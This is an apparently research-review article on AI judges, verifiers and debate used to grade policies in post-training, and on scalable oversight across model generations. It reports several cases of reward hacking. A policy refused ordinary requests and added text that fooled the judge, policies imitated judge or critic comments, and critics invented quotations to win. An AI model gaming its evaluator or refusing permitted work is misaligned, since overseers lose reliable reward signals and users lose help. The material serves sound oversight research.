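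No people graded the stories, but as a check, Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies in two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval of 42% to 63%, which is too uncertain to show which type of judge is better. The check does suggest that the gold evaluator overstated the difference. The gold evaluator gave the answer-only policies leads of 135 and 269 Elo, which imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. Qwen3-235B preferred their stories in 17 of 40 pairs in the first setting and 25 of 40 in the second, and both intervals lie entirely below the implied rates.

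### When reasoning judges look better

Seven months earlier, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* had reported nearly the opposite. Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. On a scale of 0 to 9, it scored answers to a broad mix of instructions, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. They then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

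Every policy trained against an answer-only judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Gold scores kept rising for policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

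The judges' test scores would not have predicted this. On a scale of agreement with the gold evaluator where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. When the answer-only judge also received rubrics written by the gold evaluator, it scored 89.7, slightly above the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 89.3, but policies still hacked it.

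However, the Llama policy trained against the smaller reasoning judge got its high gold scores through the manipulation described earlier. In all of the more than 100 outputs that Yixin Liu and colleagues inspected, it declined an ordinary request and added text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. They rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times to guard against the trick, but it still worked. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, which placed this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5.

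The gold evaluator therefore no longer measured quality. A judge that had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b seems to have led the policy to tricks that work on gpt-oss-120b. Such a judge is harder to exploit in ways its teacher would detect, but it does not protect against errors the two share.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Raychev and colleagues | Yixin Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
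| Task | Creative writing | General instructions |
| Gold evaluator | Qwen3-32B, answer-only | gpt-oss-120b, with reasoning |
| How reasoning judges learned | Reinforcement learning on verdicts | Imitating the gold evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
| Policy training | Online preference optimization, about 460 steps | Group relative policy optimization, up to 1,200 steps |
| Judges that led to higher gold ratings | Answer-only, in 7 of 8 settings | Reasoning |

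The most likely explanation is how the reasoning judges were trained. Yixin Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold evaluator almost as often as before (85.1 versus 85.9), but policies hacked it much as they hacked the answer-only judges. The two studies' results are therefore much closer when their training methods are alike.

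Lai and colleagues found a plausible mechanism. When they rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that were based on wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required the right reasons, accuracy rose to 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. Policies trained against the second judge averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks, while those trained against the first averaged 59.4. AI judges also grade some of those benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, so part of that difference may come from policies being better at persuading AI judges.

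The gold evaluators may explain the rest of the disagreement. Each study's gold evaluator favoured policies trained with its own kind of judge, answer-only in one study and reasoning in the other. Nobody has graded policies from both kinds of judge with both kinds of gold evaluator, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of gold evaluator. The training algorithm is a less likely cause, because Yixin Liu and colleagues got the same result when their judges compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

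Across the studies, larger judges generally help, and a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to predict how useful it will be in training. A developer could instead try each candidate judge in a short training run, but the run might be too short to show what the policy eventually learns. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. A 500-step trial would have missed this jump, which probably came from the policies finding an effective trick.

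## Can evaluators keep pace where checking is easier than doing?

An evaluator can be much weaker than a policy and still grade it correctly if checking an answer is easier than producing one. In August 2026, three researchers working with Anthropic's Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Order 668 had been the smallest unsolved case since 2005, according to Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A short program can check the matrix in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, and it works equally well no matter who found the matrix.

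Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. *Checking advantage* is clearer, because the usual name is easy to confuse with the gap between a policy and its evaluator. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The computational kind applies to problems like the matrix, where finding a solution takes a long search but checking it takes little work. The factual kind resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. The aesthetic kind is the ability to recognise great writing without being able to produce it. Only the first two have right answers to measure a checker against.

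The table orders common tasks roughly from the most reliable checks to the least.

| Task | Usual evaluator | What the evaluator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Code with tests | Test suite | Faults that no test triggers |
| Informal proofs | Mathematician or AI judge | Subtle errors and missing steps |
| Facts | A model's own knowledge, or a source | Obscure or outdated claims |
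| Open-ended work | People or AI judge | Weaknesses that only experts or later events reveal |

### Formal proofs

Mathematicians and AI models write formal proofs in languages such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step. Choosing the steps takes mathematical insight, but checking them doesn't. People therefore need to trust only the kernel, not the person or model that wrote the proof.

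In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an added outside force, can produce infinite speeds. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Liu gives the length of that proof as about 17 million lines. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that others have since verified it independently. Nobody could carefully read a proof that long, but the kernel checks it by the same rules as a student's exercise. Longer proofs take more computation to check, but the evaluator needs no new skill. On formal proofs, an evaluator can therefore still grade a policy that has surpassed every human mathematician.

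These results show that a kernel can grade work at this level, but not that the laboratories used its verdicts in training. Google DeepMind did use a kernel's verdicts to train AlphaProof. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) recounts that AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, with the kernel checking which proofs were valid. In 2024, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

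Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Suppose a policy has to translate a conjecture about even numbers into Lean and then prove it. If the translation includes a condition that no number meets, the statement is trivially true and the kernel will accept a very short proof. A policy rewarded for such proofs could learn to mistranslate. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof matches the informal one. A person or an AI judge still has to check the statement, though this is manageable because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

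### Code with tests

Running a program is also an easy and reliable way to check it, at least on the cases someone has thought to test. Reddy and Karmakar compared this check with a learned evaluator in a miniature programming language with six operations, such as adding 1 and doubling. Each task had a hidden program of four operations, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's. The learned evaluator was a simple statistical model that scored candidates without running them, based on their length and on which operations and pairs of operations they contained.

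The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of N candidates. A single candidate's true score averaged 0.08. When they picked by running the programs, the true score rose steadily to 0.83 for the best of 2,048. When they picked by the learned evaluator's score, the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the evaluator's score kept rising. In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of falling.

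Reddy and Karmakar also calculate how much an imperfect checker reduces the gain from choosing among many candidates. If the checker's scores and the true scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the candidate it scores highest out of N has an expected true score roughly ρ√(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The exact version of this formula implies that a checker with a correlation of 0.5 needs nearly 3,000 candidates to match the expected gain a perfect checker gets from 16. The calculation leaves out overoptimization.

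Running some of the code can also keep a learned evaluator accurate. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a policy against a frozen reward model, the true score fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the reward model on the results of running about a tenth of the programs, the true score was six times as high as with the frozen model. Retraining it on an AI judge's labels worked less well with the same budget. These experiments are small, so they show that the method can work but not how much it would help a frontier lab.

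Unlike a proof checker, a test suite covers only some cases. Zhao and colleagues found that the worst overestimates grew with program size, so someone has to write more complete tests as policies take on larger jobs.

### Training a verifier for informal proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a *generator* (the policy) to write such proofs and a *verifier* to grade them without a reference solution. Both models come from DeepSeek-V3.2, so they are the same size.

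DeepSeek first collected 17,503 contest problems, had an existing model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to list a proof's flaws and score the proof. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematician's, as long as the verifier's output followed the required format.

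A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing flaws that did not exist. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, since the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the reward.

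Next, DeepSeek trained the generator against the verifier. When asked to assess its own proofs, the generator tended to call them correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore had it follow each proof with a self-evaluation, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-evaluation × quality of self-evaluation

A worthless proof that the generator presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof with an honest and well-argued admission of failure earns 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate evaluation earns 1. But every term depends on the verifier, so if the verifier misses a flaw, the generator can earn full marks for a wrong proof that it claims is correct.

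As the generator improved, its proofs contained flaws that the verifier could miss in a single reading. To label these proofs, DeepSeek had the verifier read each one many times. The meta-verifier then reviewed each report of a flaw several times, and a report counted only if most of the reviews confirmed it. A proof got the lowest score from any reading if enough confirmed reports gave it that score. It got a 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. The labeled proofs became training data for the next verifier.

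Repeated reading works because each reading is another chance to catch a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that one reading has a 20% chance of catching a particular flaw. Sixteen independent readings then have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if each reading also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound proof, sixteen readings have an 81% chance of raising at least one. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms, which is easier than the verifier's task because confirming a reported flaw takes less skill than finding one.

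In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels aligned well with experts' judgments, but they give no rate of agreement. The method also cannot catch a flaw that the verifier always misses. A proof with such a flaw gets a score of 1 however many times the verifier reads it, and the next verifier then learns that such proofs are correct.

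### Which results did people grade?

Mathematicians graded the main results. With extensive search, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. DeepSeek's experts also graded its work on IMO-ProofBench, Google DeepMind's set of 60 problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

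The search for the contest answers tested the verifier hard, because it selected proofs by their scores. The model began with 64 proofs of each problem, read each proof 64 times, and revised the highest-scoring ones for up to 16 rounds. The experts then assessed the highest-scoring proof. For the problems they judged fully solved, that proof had passed all 64 readings, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own proofs. This is good evidence that the policy had not just learned to fool the verifier, at least on contest problems.

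Two other sets of results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded them. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition. Of the three models, only DeepSeek's had trained against this kind of verifier, so part of its lead may come from training to produce what the verifier rewards. In the second, proofs of harder problems scored higher after repeated revisions.

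### More readings or longer ones

A laboratory can use extra grading computation to produce more judgments or longer ones. DeepSeek-GRM, a general-purpose judge that DeepSeek introduced in April 2025, samples several judgments in parallel and uses a second model to guide the vote among them. On benchmarks for reward models, this method could improve results more than scaling up training did, although the judge still had difficulty with some tasks.

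*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning helped verifiers of difficult mathematics much more than extra votes did. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The study tested 29 verifiers on how many correct steps they accepted and how many wrong steps they rejected. It combined the two shares into an average that is low if either share is low, and on which a coin toss would score 50.

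Letting OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its score from 61.5 to 74.6, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b rose from 59.7 to 70.9. But a majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by the smaller model hardly improved on a single quick reading. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier has to work through a proof in order, so many quick readings can't replace a careful one. Majority voting may also discard flaws that only a few readings catch. If each reading had a 20% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 16 would probably catch it, but a majority almost never would.

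OSVerify, an open-source system that Liu helped develop, avoids this problem much as DeepSeek does. One agent splits a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and another decides whether each error is real and serious. The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All methods used gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
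|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote among 16 judgments | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify, with the second agent trained for its task | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A score of 0 means the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by passing everything. Voting helped more here than in Pandit and colleagues' test, perhaps because a developer can lower the number of votes needed to reject a solution. Each set has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so the limit allows just one or two wrong rejections and the percentages are imprecise. Still, OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so its advantage did not come only from more computation.

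### Subtler errors from stronger policies

Extra computation helps little if the verifier cannot recognise the errors. In Hard2Verify, weak verifiers failed mainly by passing almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones. Such weaknesses did not show up on older tests. A 72-billion-parameter reward model built to grade mathematical steps scored 78.3 at finding the first error in solutions from an earlier benchmark, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

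Verifiers that were better at solving hard problems were also generally better at finding errors, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a solution may require some basic ability to solve the problem. The three models that wrote the solutions also served as verifiers, and all three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more easily than errors by the other two. So a verifier of fixed ability will probably catch a smaller share of policies' errors as the policies improve.

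Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic that a verifier can be weaker than the best policies. When each of the three models graded its own solutions, it usually graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. But this is a weak test, because a model that marked every step as correct would get the same share right in grading as in writing. To do better, it only has to catch more real errors than it raises false alarms.

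Informal proofs in research mathematics can already be hard to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. According to Liu, three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived.

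A stronger verifier is not always necessary, because a well-organised search by a weaker model can find errors that stronger models miss. Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft proof of a conjecture in number theory. OSVerify, running an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. The system's developers chose which cases to publish, so these successes do not show how often the system fails.

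### Facts in the middle range

Reasoning helps less with facts, because a model usually cannot work out a fact it never learned. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences about each. They then tested the models on stating each fact and on telling true versions from false ones. The models learned to check facts before they learned to state them. The advantage in checking usually disappeared with further training, once the models could do both.

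GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with real facts. They were good at both stating and checking recent share prices, which many sources record, but never became reliable at both for winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage. Basketball scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning did not eliminate this difference between stating and checking.

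An AI judge therefore has a useful checking advantage only on facts that are neither too obscure nor too familiar. The judge has already learned the familiar facts, so the problem is the obscure ones, and a research report can contain many of them. To check those, the judge needs to look up a source, and the task becomes comparing a claim with a text.

A judge may also reward a policy for outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to their invented facts and continued training, the models stated only the new answers but accepted both the new and the old. Small judges distilled from larger models (trained to imitate them) may accept too many false answers, because distilled models kept more of their ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones. However, further training on unrelated facts damaged checking less than recall, so a model may still recognise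 facts that it can no longer state.

### How self-training uses up the advantage

A model can also lose its checking advantage by training on its own verdicts. Suppose a model has GPT 5.4's success rates on those basketball scores and writes 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. As a judge, it accepts 40 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Training on these 46 might teach it to write only the kind of answers it accepts, 87% of which are correct. But it would then accept everything it writes, so it could no longer identify the 13% that are wrong. Improvement would stop unless the judge got new information or learned to check more carefully.

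DeepSeek's automatic labels are meant to prevent this. Many readings, followed by confirmation, catch flaws that a single reading misses. Training the verifier on the results then improves each single reading. The benefit presumably shrinks as one reading becomes nearly as good as many. At that point, the verifier would need experts, a formal checker or a critic trained against the policy. DeepSeek ran only two rounds without human labels, too few to show how long the improvement can last.

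### Open-ended work

Evaluators find it hardest to take advantage of easier checking in open-ended work, where there may be no agreed answer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, it cites a study in which frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. One round of tests can show a difference, but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

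Evaluators may help explain why policies do better at mathematics and code than at open-ended work such as writing research papers. A policy learns fastest from accurate rewards, so poor grading of research papers would slow improvement in writing them. In that case, the difference between the two kinds of task could grow without policies pulling further ahead of their evaluators on open-ended work. But policies may carry over skills from mathematics and code. They could then pull ahead of the evaluators of open-ended work without having learned much from their grades.

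Williams argues that sceptics of very rapid AI progress, including Narayanan, show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect, not that it is heading in a different direction. Williams cites a finding by the research organisation METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. This is strong evidence of progress in software, where programs can check much of the work. It is weaker evidence of progress on open-ended tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues do describe uneven progress.

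Tasks that seem too hard to grade automatically can become gradable. Informal proofs long seemed too hard, but DeepSeek's verifier now grades contest proofs well enough to train a strong policy. That worked partly because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, whereas experts agree less about what makes a good research paper or good strategic advice.

Other claims do have a clear answer, but it may take years to arrive. Reddy and Karmakar give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, which nobody yet knows how to state in a form a proof checker could verify. They propose having models express such claims as probabilities and rewarding the models according to what eventually happens. In the meantime, a learned model would predict the outcomes. Their experiments used programs, whose results arrive almost immediately. With drug targets, a policy could exploit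 the learned model's errors for years before any trial exposed them.

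## Can a weaker evaluator grade a stronger policy, generation after generation?

On tasks that no program can check, a lab may have to train each new model using the verdicts of a weaker one, such as the previous generation. The weaker judge then needs help to notice errors it would miss alone. That help can come from a critic as capable as the policy, and experiments in 2026 began to show when this works for a single generation. Over many generations, the outcome depends on whether models improve as quickly at judging as at misleading a judge, and there is much less evidence about that.

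### How debate training works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue about an answer, and a weaker judge decides which of them is right. The judge can check a flaw that one model points out instead of having to find it in a long answer. Suppose a policy writes a 40-line solution to a counting problem and forgets the case n = 0. A judge reading the solution alone may miss that case. If the opposing model mentions it, the judge only has to work through one small example.

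Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge answer questions, without using the verdicts to train a policy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained on a reading task.

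In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the reward came from a debate. The policy answered each problem, and a critic wrote a short argument against the answer. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the policy got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

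One network plays both the policy and the critic, with different prompts, and learns from both rewards. The critic can therefore grow stronger along with the policy even though the judge never changes. This is the main reason to hope that debate will keep working as models improve. After training, the developer keeps only the policy role. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. The critic may even lie, as long as the policy learns to give better answers.

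### One generation on competition mathematics

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The frozen judge, which stood in for a previous generation, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved about 66% of the problems itself, and the policy soon overtook it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
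| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). This gain is small, and the critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. After the peak, accuracy declined with the judge alone, but with a critic it stayed near its peak for many more steps, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers about as well as before.

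The policy graded by the judge alone also learned to add comments to its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a real critic, the policy did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts, and the judge kept working through the mathematics.

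Habits that fool a judge seem to carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the policy rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than when trained on all of them, while the policy rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. One explanation is that a judge makes similar errors on many problems, whereas different problems take different mathematics to solve. If so, even a few prompts with exploitable grading could affect a policy's behaviour on many others.

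The evidence comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. The reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high, because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy's answers, so some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower training.

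### A weaker judge and an unruly critic

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see what happens when it falls further behind the policy. They turned off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge alone, reward hacking set in faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's accuracy, and letting the policy reply to the critic slowed it more. With both the critique and the reply, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with a critic. The reply had brought no advantage with the standard judge.

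More debate can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, even though much of the debate was poor. Critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations from the solution, and the policy replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge still graded better with these exchanges than without them, and Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why.

Critics could also exploit the standard judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, because the policy lost even when its answers were correct and so had little to learn from. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left critics less room to explain subtle errors. One of the prompts included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to attack them anyway because its reward was 1 − r. Kenton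 and colleagues think that a critic will hack the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

A separate test suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change. A stronger critic is of limited use to such a judge.

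Each task also had a definite answer, which made judging easier. In open-ended work, a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. But the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, which made the tasks harder. Even after confirming a flaw in the reasoning, it might have to solve the problem to reach a verdict.

### Which judges benefit from a critic?

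Other experiments suggest that a critic helps only some judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, without training either. The stronger model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model also assessed the answer and could agree or disagree.

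The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's labels. The measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in the sampled or reviewed cases where its verdict was right.

| Critic and judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
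|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written.

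*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. One programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program accepted some impossible requests, such as n = 3 and s = 3, although the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5. The judge passed the program when it had no critic to help. When the critic supplied the lower bound and a failing case, the judge worked through them and rejected the program. In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed at n = 0, but the judge dismissed the objection after describing a special case for n = 0 that was not in the code.

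All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate improved results in only three of the five pairings, so a checking advantage alone did not make debate useful. The critic also had to be better than the judge. A stronger policy brings a stronger critic, which can help the judge more, but only if the judge can still check what the critic points out. With five pairings, Elasky and colleagues could not separate these two conditions from general capability, since the three pairings that improved were also the most capable.

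In the three pairings that improved, the critic reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, the error that matters most for training, by 7 to 10 percentage points. It hardly changed how often they rejected correct ones. A policy trained on the improved labels would get less reward for bad work, at least until it learned to exploit the remaining errors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges of debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose the correct claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single adviser did not help. Among AI judges that had no beliefs planted in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3%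 to 47.5%. Most of the other models showed no clear change.

The human result is encouraging because people may have to judge models more capable than themselves. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and because about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject, they had more room to improve than the stronger AI judges. The Gemma result also shows that debate can make a weak judge worse, so a laboratory cannot assume that adding a critic will do no harm.

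### Does the critic need training too?

Training a critic takes extra compute and could teach it to exploit the judge, so it would be convenient if a prompt were enough. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, replaced training with selection among many samples, which takes less compute. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then select more strongly for convincing solutions, convincing critiques, or both.

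On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised the judge's scores and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most convincing critiques did not measurably change accuracy. Giving the policy a turn to reply raised accuracy on programming and logic problems and lowered it on formal proofs. The main results come from 28 problems.

By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that wasn't trained alongside the policy worked no better than the judge alone. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Picking the best of 20 solutions moves only about 2 nats from the original policy, and a prompted critic may catch most errors at that distance. Over long training, the policy could learn ways around any fixed critic. If so, training the critic matters most for the heavily trained policies that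 laboratories care about.

Training both sides does not always work either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two 1-billion-parameter models with a more elaborate protocol. One model splits a claim into smaller claims, the other estimates how likely each is to be true, and the first chooses which to pursue. The models learned to exploit the estimates or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's theoretical incentives and the behaviour reinforcement learning produces. They argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure, but we cannot infer much about frontier models from results at this scale.

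Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which debate training raised the policy's accuracy on easier mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Debate has improved answers in two training experiments, though judge hacking by critics was a problem in both. The evidence so far suggests that debate can help a weaker judge through one generation of training, when tasks have clear answers and the critic is carefully limited.

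### What happens as both models improve?

Engels and colleagues offer a simple way to model oversight over many generations, as a game that either the evaluator or the policy wins. Each AI model has a rating for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It also has two task ratings based on its results in the game, one as evaluator and one as policy.

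All the ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which only differences count. If the policy's task rating exceeds the evaluator's by a deficit D, the evaluator succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The evaluator succeeds half the time with no deficit, 9% of the time with a 400-point deficit, and 91% of the time with a 400-point lead.

The model assumes that a task rating rises in a straight line with general ability, between two flat stretches. Below the first point where the line bends, a model is too weak to play the game at all. Above the second, more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. Between them, let g be the policy's general ability and L the lag, meaning how far the evaluator's general ability is behind. Then

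policy's task rating = p + s_P × g

evaluator's task rating = e + s_E × (g − L)

Here s_P and s_E are the slopes, which show how much each side gains at its task from one more point of general ability. The constants p and e set the starting heights of the two lines. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives the deficit:

D = (p − e) + s_E × L + (s_P − s_E) × g

If the lag stays constant, only the last term changes as models improve. If the slopes are equal, that term is zero, so the deficit stays the same and the evaluator succeeds as often in the tenth generation as in the first. If the policy's slope is steeper, the deficit grows with every gain in ability, even though the evaluator also improves. If the evaluator's slope is steeper, the deficit shrinks.

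An invented case shows how much the slopes matter. The lag is always 100 points and the two lines start at the same height.

| Policy's general ability | Deficit: policy slope 1.2, evaluator slope 1.0 | Evaluator succeeds | Deficit: policy slope 1.0, evaluator slope 1.2 | Evaluator succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36% | 120 | 33% |
| 500 | 200 | 24% | 20 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 15% | −80 | 61% |

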